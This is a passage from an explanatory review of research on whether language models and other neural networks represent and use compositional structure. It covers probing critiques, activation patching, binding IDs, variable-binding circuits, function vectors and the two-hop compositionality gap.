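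The labels may also have lowered the scores. The AddOne example about the runner removes an adjective, but the data set inserts one. *Most "Babies" Are "Little" and Most "Problems" Are "Huge"* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016), which introduced the data set, defines the task this way. In Hugging Face's copy of the data, *add one rte*, "Children playing on the beach" doesn't entail "Children playing on the rocky beach". If the prompts reversed the order of the sentences but kept the original labels, many correct answers would count as errors. This could explain scores as low as 18.0, although a tendency to answer "entailed" would explain them too.

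PLANE assigns its labels by rule, based on the kind of adjective and the form of the sentence. Bertolini and colleagues acknowledge that the rule labels "a small mouse is a small animal" as not entailed because it ignores the fact that mice are small. A model that uses this fact to judge the sentence entailed is scored as wrong.

COMPCOMB has neither problem, and most models did well on it. Ten of the twelve scored at least 66%, where guessing would give 50%. The other two were close to chance, but with only 45 items, a few unusual words can change a score considerably.

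### What the probes had to learn

Dhar and colleagues recorded each model's internal states at every fifth layer while it processed each question. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained a linear probe to predict the correct label from these states. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total is above a threshold. The probes beat a random baseline across models and layers, usually by the widest margin in the middle layers. Their scores also varied less between versions of a model than the prompted scores did.

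Dhar and colleagues don't define the random baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal on AddOne. Guessing by coin toss gives a weighted F1 of about 57 there, while a probe that always predicted "not entailed" would get 78.49 without using anything in the internal states.

Even 78.49 is too low a baseline. Pavlick and Callison-Burch reached 92% accuracy by guessing each adjective's most common label in the training set, and their human annotators agreed with one another 93% of the time. The noun does matter in some cases. If someone has a baby, it is probably fine to say that they have a little baby, but someone who has control doesn't have little control. Such cases are too rare in the test set to affect the score much, so a probe could do very well by recognising the adjective alone.

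A probe could also do well on PLANE without finding any state that combines an adjective with a noun, because the label depends only on the kind of adjective and the form of the sentence. Suppose the probe adds 2 for adjectives like "red", 0 for adjectives like "small" and −2 for adjectives like "fake", then adds 1 for the first two sentence forms and subtracts 1 for the third. If it predicts "yes" whenever the total is positive, it gets eight of the nine cells in the PLANE table right. It fails only on "a fake gun is a fake weapon", where the total is −3 but the answer is "yes". No linear probe can get all nine cells right by adding separate contributions for the adjective and the form. Results for adjectives like "fake" would therefore be much more informative than an overall score.

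This strategy still requires the states to distinguish kinds of adjective, since the published training and test sets share no adjectives or nouns. But that is information about single words, and some of it may come from how the software splits words into tokens. Bertolini and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 model, on PLANE, and it reached 85% accuracy on new words. Their analysis suggests that it relied partly on whether an adjective was split into several tokens, which was more common for some kinds of adjective than for others.

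For COMPCOMB, Dhar and colleagues used cosine similarity rather than a trained probe. They checked whether the vector for "coat" was more similar to the vector for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". A model could pass this check if it learned "trenchcoat" as a single word that occurs in the same contexts as "coat", without representing how "trench" contributes to its meaning.

The reported divergence between internal states and answers is therefore weaker than it looks. On PLANE, some models gave constant answers although their states carried information about the correct label, which suggests that a lack of information was not the only obstacle. But that information may have been about adjectives alone, and the experiment doesn't show that it was about composition. Dhar and colleagues also say they haven't established a causal link between the internal states and the answers, and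 suggest causal interventions as the next step.

Behaviour gives better evidence that language models combine adjectives with nouns. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) examines phrases that never appear in a large corpus, such as "counterfeit scarf". Whether a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf depends on the noun as well as the adjective. A model could try to answer by analogy with phrases it has seen. The study found that analogy gives similar results in many cases but can't account for all of them. This supports an earlier conclusion that language models use some composition in these inferences, but it doesn't show how.

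### When the probe does the work

A high probe score may reflect what the probe learned during its own training. Dhar and colleagues had 60,012 labelled PLANE examples for training probes. A probe can also learn the unusual rule about small mice from these examples, while a prompted model would have to guess it, so their scores are not directly comparable.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this problem called a control task. The experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. In AddOne, for instance, the experimenter could toss a coin for each adjective and use the result to label every sentence that contains it. The language model can't have represented the results of coin tosses made after its training. If the probe does well on new sentences with the same adjectives, it must have memorised which label goes with which adjective.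 Hewitt and Liang call a probe selective if it does well on the real task and badly on the control task.

A selective probe on AddOne would be better evidence that the states contain the relevant information in an accessible form. It would satisfy the information condition but not the use condition. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can decode properties a network doesn't need for its task.

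A control task also can't show how the information is organised. A network might store "small elephant" and "small mouse" as unrelated patterns, and a probe trained on enough examples could still learn to read both. If the states are compositional, the vector for a phrase should be systematically related to the vectors for its parts, and two recent measures test for this.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

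In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation. The logarithm is one, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. An and Du (2026) apply this idea to internal states in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*. If a network is compositional, a single rule should produce the vectors for both "jump twice" and "walk twice" from the vectors for their parts.

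They train a small function to make this prediction. Homomorphism error is the average distance between the predicted vector and the network's actual vector:

error = average of d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂)).

Here Φ(e) is the network's vector for the expression e, ∘ combines two expressions, ⋆ is the learned function that combines two vectors, and d is a distance.

An and Du trained small transformers on commands like those in SCAN and tested them on longer commands. To make learning harder, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words such as "foo" into the training commands. As the number of these words rose from 0 to 15, average accuracy fell from about 47% to 42%, and the homomorphism error for words like "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012. A curve fitted to this error explained 73% of the variation in accuracy. When they trained other networks with a penalty for high homomorphism error,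 accuracy on the longer commands improved (p = 0.023).

The measure has a problem, however. An and Du describe the vector for "jump twice" as the average of the network's vectors for "jump" and "twice". If these are (1, 2) and (3, 0), the vector for the phrase is (2, 1). In the version with the penalty, the function receives both vectors and has to predict their average, which it can do perfectly for any two vectors, including those of a network that has learned nothing.

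The version that measures the error in trained networks gives the function only the vector for "jump". The error then mostly reflects how much the vector for "twice" varies across commands. Meaningless words would probably increase this variation because a transformer's vectors depend on the surrounding text. Error and accuracy may therefore be linked only because the same noise affected both. The penalty did improve accuracy, but we can't tell whether it made the networks more compositional or helped in another way, such as keeping their vectors small.

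A better version would use a vector that the network itself computes for the phrase and test the function on phrases it wasn't trained on. Even then, a low error wouldn't be enough, because a network that only added up its word vectors would have zero error but would represent "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" identically.

### Linear factorisation

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied a more specific structure in networks that classify images. An image's internal state is linearly factored if it is the sum of one vector for each property. For example, the vector for a blue square would be

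u(blue square) = u(blue) + u(square).

The network can then work out combinations it has never seen. If we take the vector for a red square, subtract the one for a red circle and add the one for a blue circle, the red and circle parts cancel and leave the vector for a blue square. CLIP mostly failed at the same kind of arithmetic with "mug on table".

Uselis and colleagues prove that, with this structure, examples of each colour with two shapes and each shape with two colours are enough to train a classifier that gets every other combination right. With ten colours and ten shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. A single pairing for each colour and shape isn't enough, because if every red object is a square and every square is red, the classifier can't learn to tell the two properties apart.

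The proof also requires the vectors for different colours and shapes to be almost entirely independent, spanning 2n − 1 dimensions for n colours and n shapes, or 19 in the example with ten of each. The training combinations must also be connected. If red and blue occur only with squares and circles, while green and yellow occur only with triangles and stars, the training data don't determine how to classify a red star.

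Uselis and colleagues trained networks on different shares of the possible combinations. They also trained linear probes on examples of all the combinations, including those the network hadn't seen. When networks had trained on between 25% and 75% of the combinations, the probes read each property with 100% accuracy, but the networks classified only 60–80% of the unseen combinations correctly. When networks had trained on more than 75%, the sum of the separate vectors explained over 80% of the variation in the internal states, and accuracy on unseen combinations rose above 90% on most data sets.

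These results are good evidence that a probe can succeed before a network has compositional structure. The probes did well because they had examples of every combination, but the network's own classifier had to generalise from the ones it had seen. The results are weaker evidence that linear structure causes generalisation, because linear structure and generalisation both increased with the variety of the training data, while more images of the same combinations hardly helped.

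Large pretrained image models had part of this structure. Uselis and colleagues estimated the separate vectors in CLIP and other models from two combinations for each colour, shape or other value, then used those vectors to classify new combinations. The best model was over 90% accurate on some properties in every data set, but no model was perfect.

These results are about images, and it isn't clear how well they apply to language. Smolensky's representation of "John loves Mary" fits the definition if we treat the subject and the object as two properties, because it is the sum of a vector for John as subject and one for Mary as object. But the proof requires training to include every noun in both positions, so it guarantees only what Hadley calls weak systematicity. For strong systematicity, the vectors for John as subject and John as object would also have to be related, and linear factorisation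 doesn't require that.

### Merging tokens into words and phrases

In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) present evidence against compositional structure in language models. They reasoned that if a model has combined several tokens into one meaning by a certain layer, replacing those tokens' vectors with a single vector should barely affect its performance. They tested this on eight models with three tasks: finding the word for a definition, giving a synonym and naming a broader category. Accuracy fell substantially, especially when they merged tokens in the early and middle layers. They concluded that models spread composition over many layers and don't complete it in any particular one.

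In the 2024 preprint *Interpreting token compositionality in LLMs*, Aljaafari and colleagues merged the tokens of each word, or of each phrase, by taking the average, the sum or the largest value at each position in their vectors. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost on the definition task when the researchers averaged the tokens within each word.

| Model | Near the first layer | A quarter of the way | Three quarters | Last layer |
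|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

Three of the four models lost less than 9 points when the vectors for a word's parts were merged a quarter of the way through the layers or later, so they could do most of the task without separate vectors for those parts. Near the first layer, Gemma lost 23.5 points when the vectors were merged by averaging, but 97.9 when they were merged by taking the largest values. The words and their structure were the same in both cases, so most of the larger loss must come from the merging method.

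Accuracy was likely to fall somewhat whatever the models represented. Aljaafari and colleagues used only questions that a model had already answered correctly, so accuracy could not rise. Merging also shortens the sequence and gives later layers vectors unlike any they processed in training.

Moreover, a model can have compositional structure even if an average can't replace the parts. Averaging word vectors, like adding them, loses word order unless the vectors record it. Averaging would harm a model that represents structure by keeping the parts separate, and Fodor and McLaughlin thought a compositional system had to keep its parts. In the models tested, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the meaning of a phrase may build up at its last token. Averaging would then mix that token's vector with earlier, less complete ones.

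The experiment is good evidence that reducing each phrase to a simple average of its tokens loses information useful to these models. It doesn't rule out other kinds of compositional structure. A useful control would be to merge the same number of neighbouring tokens across phrase boundaries, such as "dog" and "bites" in "the old dog bites the man". If this lowered accuracy more than merging "old" and "dog", that would be evidence that the model treats phrases as units, even though both merges lowered accuracy.

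## Do models use the compositional structure they carry?

A probe can find information in a network's internal states that the network never uses. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers often do activation patching, a causal intervention in which they run the model on two texts and copy an internal state from one run into the other.

### Activation patching

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used patching to study how language models keep track of which things belong together. In their main task, a model reads "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and then the same sentence about Bob and Thailand. If we ask where Bob lives, it should answer "Bangkok". We can find out what the internal states at the word "France" contribute in four steps:

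1. Run the model on this text and save its internal states at every token and layer.
2. Run it on a second text, in which Carol lives in the capital of Italy and Dave in the capital of Japan, and save those states too.
3. Replace the states at "France" with the states at "Italy", and keep all the others as they were.
4. Ask where Alice and Bob live, and have the model answer from the altered states.

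If the model now answers "Rome" for Alice and still answers "Bangkok" for Bob, the states at "France" carried information about Alice's country that the model used. If it still answers "Paris" for Alice, those states did not affect its answer.

Feng and Steinhardt got the first result with LLaMA 30B, a language model from 2023. They also copied the states for Carol and Italy together. The model then gave the right answer for Carol, but it gave roughly equal probability to every answer when asked about Alice, whose states they had overwritten.

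*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) specifies that the second text should differ from the first only in the feature under study. If the texts differed in several ways, we couldn't tell which difference had changed the answer.

### Binding vectors

The states for "Italy" came from a text that didn't mention Alice, yet the model paired Italy with her. Those states must therefore have included something that marked Italy as belonging with the first person, whoever that was. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to each person and each country:

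state at "France" = vector for France + country tag 1

The state for Alice includes person tag 1, which matches the tag for her country. Bob and Thailand get the second pair of tags. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his.

The researchers estimated the difference between the tags because they couldn't observe the tags directly. They averaged the states for the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first country. The contributions of particular countries cancel out, which leaves country tag 2 minus country tag 1. Adding this difference to the state for France and subtracting it from the state for Thailand swaps the two countries' tags.

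The table shows the expected result for the example and the actual results across 100 texts. The last column gives the share of answers that matched the original text, first for questions about the first person and then for questions about the second.

| Tags swapped | Alice | France | Bob | Thailand | Predicted answers for Alice and Bob | Answers matching the original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
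| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Paris, Bangkok | 99%, 100% |
| Countries | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Bangkok, Paris | 0%, 3% |
| People | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Bangkok, Paris | 0%, 1% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Paris, Bangkok | 97%, 99% |

Accuracy fell to almost zero, so the model was consistently giving the other person's answer. If the intervention had merely damaged the model, accuracy would have fallen towards 50%, because there were two countries to choose from. Adding random vectors of the same length had no effect.

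The tags could still have recorded each word's position in the text. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt changed the position information in the states so that the two people appeared to have traded places, but the answers hardly changed.

The tags also partly carried over to other tasks. With three pairs in each text, the model was 88% accurate when the researchers replaced its tags with ones estimated from the same task. Accuracy was 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with tags from a task about short biographies. Guessing would give 33%. The interventions worked on most of the binding tasks and worked better in larger models, in both of the model families tested. But in one question-answering task, the model instead attached the attribute directly to the entity.

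Adding a tag to a word works here because each token has its own vector. If the model stored the whole text in one vector, the pairing would be lost, because France + tag 1 + Thailand + tag 2 is the same sum whichever country has which tag.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that language models also use something like Smolensky's tensor products. If so, changing "the dog chased the cat" to "the cow chased the cat" should change an internal state by (cow − dog) ⊗ subject, and researchers could calculate the patch without running the model on the second sentence. The study fits a tensor-product approximation to each layer's states, uses it to calculate patches, and compares their effects with those of real patches.

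Texts with two or three pairs are also an easy case. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines what goes wrong in texts with more pairs. On the usual account, a model works out that Bob is in the second pair and then retrieves the second country. *Mixing Mechanisms* proposes that the model could also look for the pair that contains "Bob" or follow a pointer straight to "Thailand". If models mix these methods, swapping one kind of tag may not change the answer even though the model represents who goes with what.

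### Following a chain of variables

Matching a person to a country takes one step, but a symbol system also has to chain steps together. To study how a transformer learns to do this, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one with 37.8 million parameters on short programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the model would have to give the value of z. Each program had 17 lines, including a chain of one to four steps and other assignments irrelevant to the answer.

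The network went through three stages. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it began giving the digit on the first or second line, which worked fairly often because long chains tended to start there. Between about 34,000 and 105,000 steps, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy rose above 99.9%.

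To trace how the trained network did this, the researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain and ran the network on the altered program. They then copied its states from that run into the original run, one position at a time. If the output changed to the new digit, that position was carrying the value. In the example, the value would first appear at "8", then at the "b" in q = b and the "q" in z = q, and finally at the question.

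Attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token's vector to another's, did the copying. One head handled both the second and the third step of the chain. We would expect this if the network had learned a general rule, since a network that had memorised each kind of program separately would not need to use the same head for both steps.

The network kept digits and variable names in different parts of its vectors. Swapping only the digit part produced the predicted answer 92% of the time, and swapping only the name part did so 87% of the time. The network can therefore use a name somewhat like an address in a computer's memory to look up a value.

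The account is incomplete for the longest chains. In four-step programs, researchers could use patching to trace the value only as far as the second position, although the network still answered correctly. The 99.9% score came from programs generated the same way as the training programs, so it doesn't show that the network could follow a chain of five steps. Later steps took place in later layers, which suggests that the number of layers limits how many steps the network can follow.

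The network also kept using its first shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it usually copied that digit directly to the end of the program, and it used the general mechanism only when the shortcut would fail. A correct answer on such a program therefore doesn't show that the network has the general mechanism, even though it does.

### A circuit for new combinations

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, traced every main step of a similar computation in a smaller network. Their task resembles the artificial languages that Lake and Baroni used. A prompt might give A = red, B = blue, D = pink and the example "A S D = pink red", then ask for "B S A". S reverses the order, so the answer is "red blue". The meanings of the symbols change between prompts.

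The transformer had two layers for reading the prompt and two for writing the answer. It was 98% accurate on 2,000 new prompts. In the example, it finds the first word of the answer as follows:

1. One head looks up each symbol's position in the question. A is third and B is first.
2. Another head passes these positions on to the colours, so "red" is marked as third and "blue" as first.
3. Two more heads compare the two sides of "A S D = pink red". They mark "pink" as coming from the third position on the left and "red" as coming from the first.
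4. When the network starts its answer, a fourth kind of head reads the first colour on the right, "pink", and picks up "third".
5. The output head looks for the colour marked as third in the question, finds "red" and writes it.

For the second word, step 4 picks up "first" from the example and step 5 finds "blue". The network has in effect turned S into the instruction "third, then first", which mentions no colour and works for any symbols in the question.

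The researchers supported this account by removing the heads that pass on positions in the question, after which the output head no longer received that information. When they swapped only the positions of A and B at the first step, the output head attended to blue instead of red, as the account predicts.

That intervention redirected the output head, but Tang and colleagues had not yet managed to change the whole answer, because several heads have similar functions. Their account therefore explains the main route through the network better than the network's full behaviour.

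The circuit can also be compositional without being very general. Each rule in this task produced at most five colours and could be written as a list of positions to copy from. A network with this circuit would have no obvious way to apply a rule that can't be written this way. Goodale and Mascarenhas found similarly narrow limits in Lake and Baroni's network, though nobody has shown that their network uses the same circuit.

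### Adding function vectors

Large pretrained models also seem to represent whole tasks as vectors. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with several worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They found a small set of attention heads whose outputs carried information about the task. They averaged each head's output over many prompts and added the averages together to get what they call a function vector.

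They chose the heads by patching. They shuffled the answers in a second set of prompts so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. On these prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average from the unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

Adding a task's function vector made models much better at that task when they were given no examples. On six tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2 70B. These scores cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

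A compositional system should also be able to combine such vectors. To test this, the researchers used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France" and calculated a vector for giving the capital of the last country:

last capital = last word + first capital − first word

This is the same arithmetic that produces a blue square from a red square, a red circle and a blue circle. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy with ten examples, with a function vector taken from the combined task, and with a vector calculated from the other three tasks.

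| Task on the last word in a list | Ten examples | Vector from the combined task | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Capitalise the word | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Name the country's capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Name the product's company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Give the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Give the plural | 90% | 28% | 29% |
| Give the opposite | 25% | 2% | 7% |
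| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

On three of the eight tasks, the calculated vector worked better than ten examples. GPT-J gave the capital of the last country 32% of the time with examples and 60% of the time with the calculated vector. The vector came from the model's own states on simpler tasks, and the model still had to supply the capitals from its weights. The 32% score therefore understated what GPT-J could compute, probably because the model had trouble working out the task from the examples.

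Adding vectors failed on other tasks. Given examples, GPT-J formed past tenses and plurals correctly about 90% of the time, but with a calculated vector it did so only 29% of the time. However, vectors taken directly from those tasks did no better, so the vectors may not capture everything the model uses. French was the only task where the calculated vector did clearly worse than the direct one. Todd and colleagues suggest that adding vectors works when the model uses separate mechanisms to choose a word and to transform it.

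### Information that a network does not use

The networks in all of these studies could do the task, at least with examples. *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?* (Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues, 2024) examines a network that couldn't. This is the case described earlier as close to idle structure.

Each of their tasks was a numerical function built from six modules, and each module was a complete set of weights for a small network. A task mixed the modules in certain proportions, such as 0.7 of one and 0.3 of another, and these proportions were the task's code. The researchers gave the transformer pairs of inputs and outputs from a task, and it had to predict the output for a new input. They left some combinations of modules out of training and then tested the transformer on those.

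The transformer failed on these new combinations, even though a linear probe trained only on familiar ones could read the code from the transformer's internal states. This result is stronger than usual because a probe that had memorised the familiar combinations would have failed too.

The system generalised once the researchers added a second network and trained it together with the transformer. The second network used the transformer's output as a code that set how much of each of its own learned modules to mix, then applied the mixture to the new input.

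The experiment shows that the original transformer could work out what the task was for new combinations, but could not carry it out.

Two further tests suggest that the original transformer hadn't organised its computation around the modules. In one, the tasks came from random weights instead of the modules. The combined system failed completely, as we would expect if it could work only with modules, while the original had modest success. In the other, the researchers trained both systems on combinations that didn't link all the modules together, which should make it impossible to learn how the modules combine. The combined system then did much worse on new combinations, but the original's performance barely changed.

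These tests don't rule out that the original transformer used the code in a way that worked only for the combinations it had seen. Researchers could check this by patching the part of its states that holds the code and seeing whether its predictions change on familiar tasks. If they do, the transformer uses the code but hasn't learned a general way to use it.

Kobayashi and colleagues show mathematically how a transformer could carry out the second network's computation, so the architecture was not the limit. Training instead produced a less general solution, much as it did for the transformers that failed the COGS test of modified subjects.

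Separating the two stages is not always enough. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* compared ordinary transformers with ones that had to pass everything they learned about a task through a narrow bottleneck. The bottleneck extracted the right variables, but later processing used them poorly, and the new design generally did no better on unfamiliar tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that Kobayashi and colleagues' second network mixed modules in the same way as the procedure that generated their tasks, so much of the solution was built in.

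### From small networks to large models

Several of these detailed accounts come from small networks trained on a single task. Ni, Xiao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* that such findings may not apply to existing language models. The best comparison so far uses a task about abstract patterns.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B completes word patterns. If the example is "dog cat dog", the model should complete "sun moon" with "sun", because the first and third words match. If the example is "dog cat cat", the answer is "moon". They found that the model does this in three stages. Attention heads in early layers replace the words with abstract variables, so that "dog cat dog" becomes something like ABA. Heads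 in middle layers predict the next variable, and heads in later layers find the word it stands for.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. As in the large model, early heads turned words into variables. Instead of using the other two kinds of head, the small networks then gradually transformed the vector at the last position, depending on the pattern, until the right word could be read from it. On this task, a small network was a good guide to how the large model represents variables but not to how it uses them.

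Li and Webb also measured how much each network relied on the variables. They averaged the network's state at the third word across ABA examples and across ABB examples, then swapped the two averages. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the network then gave the answer for the opposite pattern. It was near zero with 200 training examples, when the networks hadn't learned to generalise, and 100% with 100,000.

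More surprisingly, the flip rate depended on how the words were used in training. When any word could be an A or a B, the flip rate was 98%. When half the words were always A and the other half always B, it fell to almost zero, but accuracy on ordinary test items stayed nearly perfect. These networks could succeed by learning which words were A and which were B. With a vocabulary of 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

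A low flip rate could also mean that a network stores the pattern somewhere the intervention doesn't reach. But networks trained on a small vocabulary with fixed roles also failed when the researchers reversed the roles at test time, as we would expect if they had learned about particular words.

The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed, one at a time, three transformer features that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the average flip rate stayed at 90% or higher. They found similar signs even in networks without attention. If this holds for language models, a small network trained on varied data may resemble a large model more than a network with the same architecture trained on uniform data does.

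Ni and colleagues avoided the problem by studying Vicuna-33B, a pretrained model. Their tasks combined information in the text with general knowledge, as in "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", where the answer is "animal". They found heads that respond to whether a statement is true and others that respond to whether it is false. The same heads were involved in several tasks, and interfering with important heads significantly changed performance. But they traced only eight tasks, chosen partly because the model did well on them. The results therefore show how Vicuna succeeds, but give little evidence about whether it has similar structure that it fails to use on harder tasks.

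### Do these mechanisms amount to a symbol system?

Yang and colleagues think their results suggest a way to resolve the debate between symbolic and neural accounts, in which neural networks rely on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training to reason. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes the three stages as a learned form of variable binding and symbol manipulation.

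Under the definition that Aydede drew from Fodor and Pylyshyn, models do seem to use their compositional structure in the tasks studied. Binding tags give the representations combinatorial structure, and swapping the tags changes the answers, so the processing is sensitive to that structure. Tang and colleagues' circuit applies the same list of positions to any colours.

Fodor and McLaughlin's stricter definition requires each constituent to be physically present whenever the whole is. A separate vector for each token comes closer to this than a tensor product does, since the state for France has its own place. But that state is the sum of a vector for France and a tag, so the vector for France is not strictly present by itself. The network that followed chains of variables comes even closer, because it keeps digits and names in different parts of a vector.

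It is harder to show that a whole model is a symbol system. Fodor and Pylyshyn's tape machine applies one rule to expressions of any length, but researchers have tested these mechanisms only on a few pairs, four steps or five colours. The network trained on programs also kept a shortcut alongside its general method, and a classical system wouldn't need one. Someone defending the view that models are symbol systems could attribute the limits on length to memory, as Fodor and Pylyshyn did for people, but memory doesn't explain the shortcut.

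The results also bear on the demand that connectionists explain why systematicity is necessary. Feng and Steinhardt found binding tags in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, and Li and Webb found that several architectures learned abstract variables whenever the data were varied enough. This supports Chalmers's suggestion that networks might reliably become compositional under normal conditions. But Fodor and McLaughlin wanted the architecture to guarantee this outcome, and the transformer architecture doesn't. When the same transformer was trained on words with fixed roles, it scored almost perfectly but showed little sign of using variables.

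## Why do models that know two facts often fail to combine them?

A trained network can follow a chain of variables written out in its input, but language models have more trouble when the links of the chain are facts stored in their weights. A two-hop question, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", requires two such facts. The performer is John Lennon, and his spouse is Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two facts. If x is the song, f maps a song to its performer, and g maps a person to their spouse, the answer is g(f(x)).

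### The compositionality gap

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 chains of this kind and tested three small language models on them. Qwen3-1.7B answered all 20 first-hop questions and all 20 second-hop questions correctly, but only 12 of the 20 combined questions. Its compositionality gap, the share of combined questions it missed despite answering both hops correctly, was therefore 40%. With a second wording of the combined questions, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. When the models went wrong, they typically answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

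Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022. They tested GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall separately (recounted in Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*). The gap did not shrink in larger models, according to *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024).

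Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap in newer models, using 100 questions from each of four tasks. The table compares either a small model with a large one or a model that answers directly with one that first writes out its reasoning.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
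| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (writes out reasoning) | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini (writes out reasoning) | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. The gap was no smaller in the 405-billion-parameter Llama than in the 70-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had smaller gaps, but they could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before they answered, so their results don't show that they combine facts better internally.

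Part of the gap may come from an auxiliary factor, the difficulty of working out what the task is. The prompts contained ten solved examples but usually no description of the task, because a description might have nudged the models towards working in two steps. A model might see "Heartbreak Hotel" paired with 1935 and have to infer that the task is to give the birth year of the song's artist. This is harder to guess than either "name the artist" or "give the artist's birth year". GPT-J seemed to have the same trouble inferring a combined task from ten examples.

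### Two routes to the answer

The gap doesn't explain correct answers either, because a model can get a two-hop question right without combining the two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the bridge entity inside Llama 3 3B. In its last step, a language model turns an internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to states from earlier layers to estimate which token each state is closest to.

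In one task, the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite. For "bogus", the opposite is "authentic" and the answer is "auténtico". On tasks like this, the logit lens showed the intermediate word ranking high in the middle layers before the answer replaced it. In another task, the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, such as 1942 for *Cape Fear*, directed by Martin Scorsese. Here the logit lens showed no sign of the director in any layer, even when the model got the year right.

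Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first route compositional and the second direct. They scored each example by the reciprocal of the intermediate word's best rank, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. About 82% of examples scored below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so it was usually quite clear which route the model took.

Whether the model computed the intermediate word depended on how its vectors for inputs and answers were arranged. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the vector for any input gives something close to the vector for its answer. The better this worked for a task, the less the model computed the intermediate word (r² = 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none). It seems that if training has placed inputs and answers in a regular arrangement, the model can answer without computing the intermediate word.

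Accuracy was only weakly related to the route the model took (r² = 0.22), so a correct answer to a two-hop question is poor evidence that the model composed two facts. The logit lens could have missed directors whom the model represents in a different format from its output words, but a second decoding method and an intervention on the internal states gave similar results.

A model can also skip the bridge because it has seen the question's subject and the answer together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because many texts mention it alongside Johansson, or because it is a common answer to questions about countries. They therefore exclude questions whose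 subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

Even a model that fails the first hop may still have used the bridge. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents, each containing one of the facts. One question asked what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. To answer, a model has to find the bridge, Shirley Temple, in one document and her post as chief of protocol in the other. When questions were in Chinese and at least one document was in another language, the model couldn't name the bridge when asked directly in 33% of the cases it answered correctly. When everything was in English, the figure was 7%.

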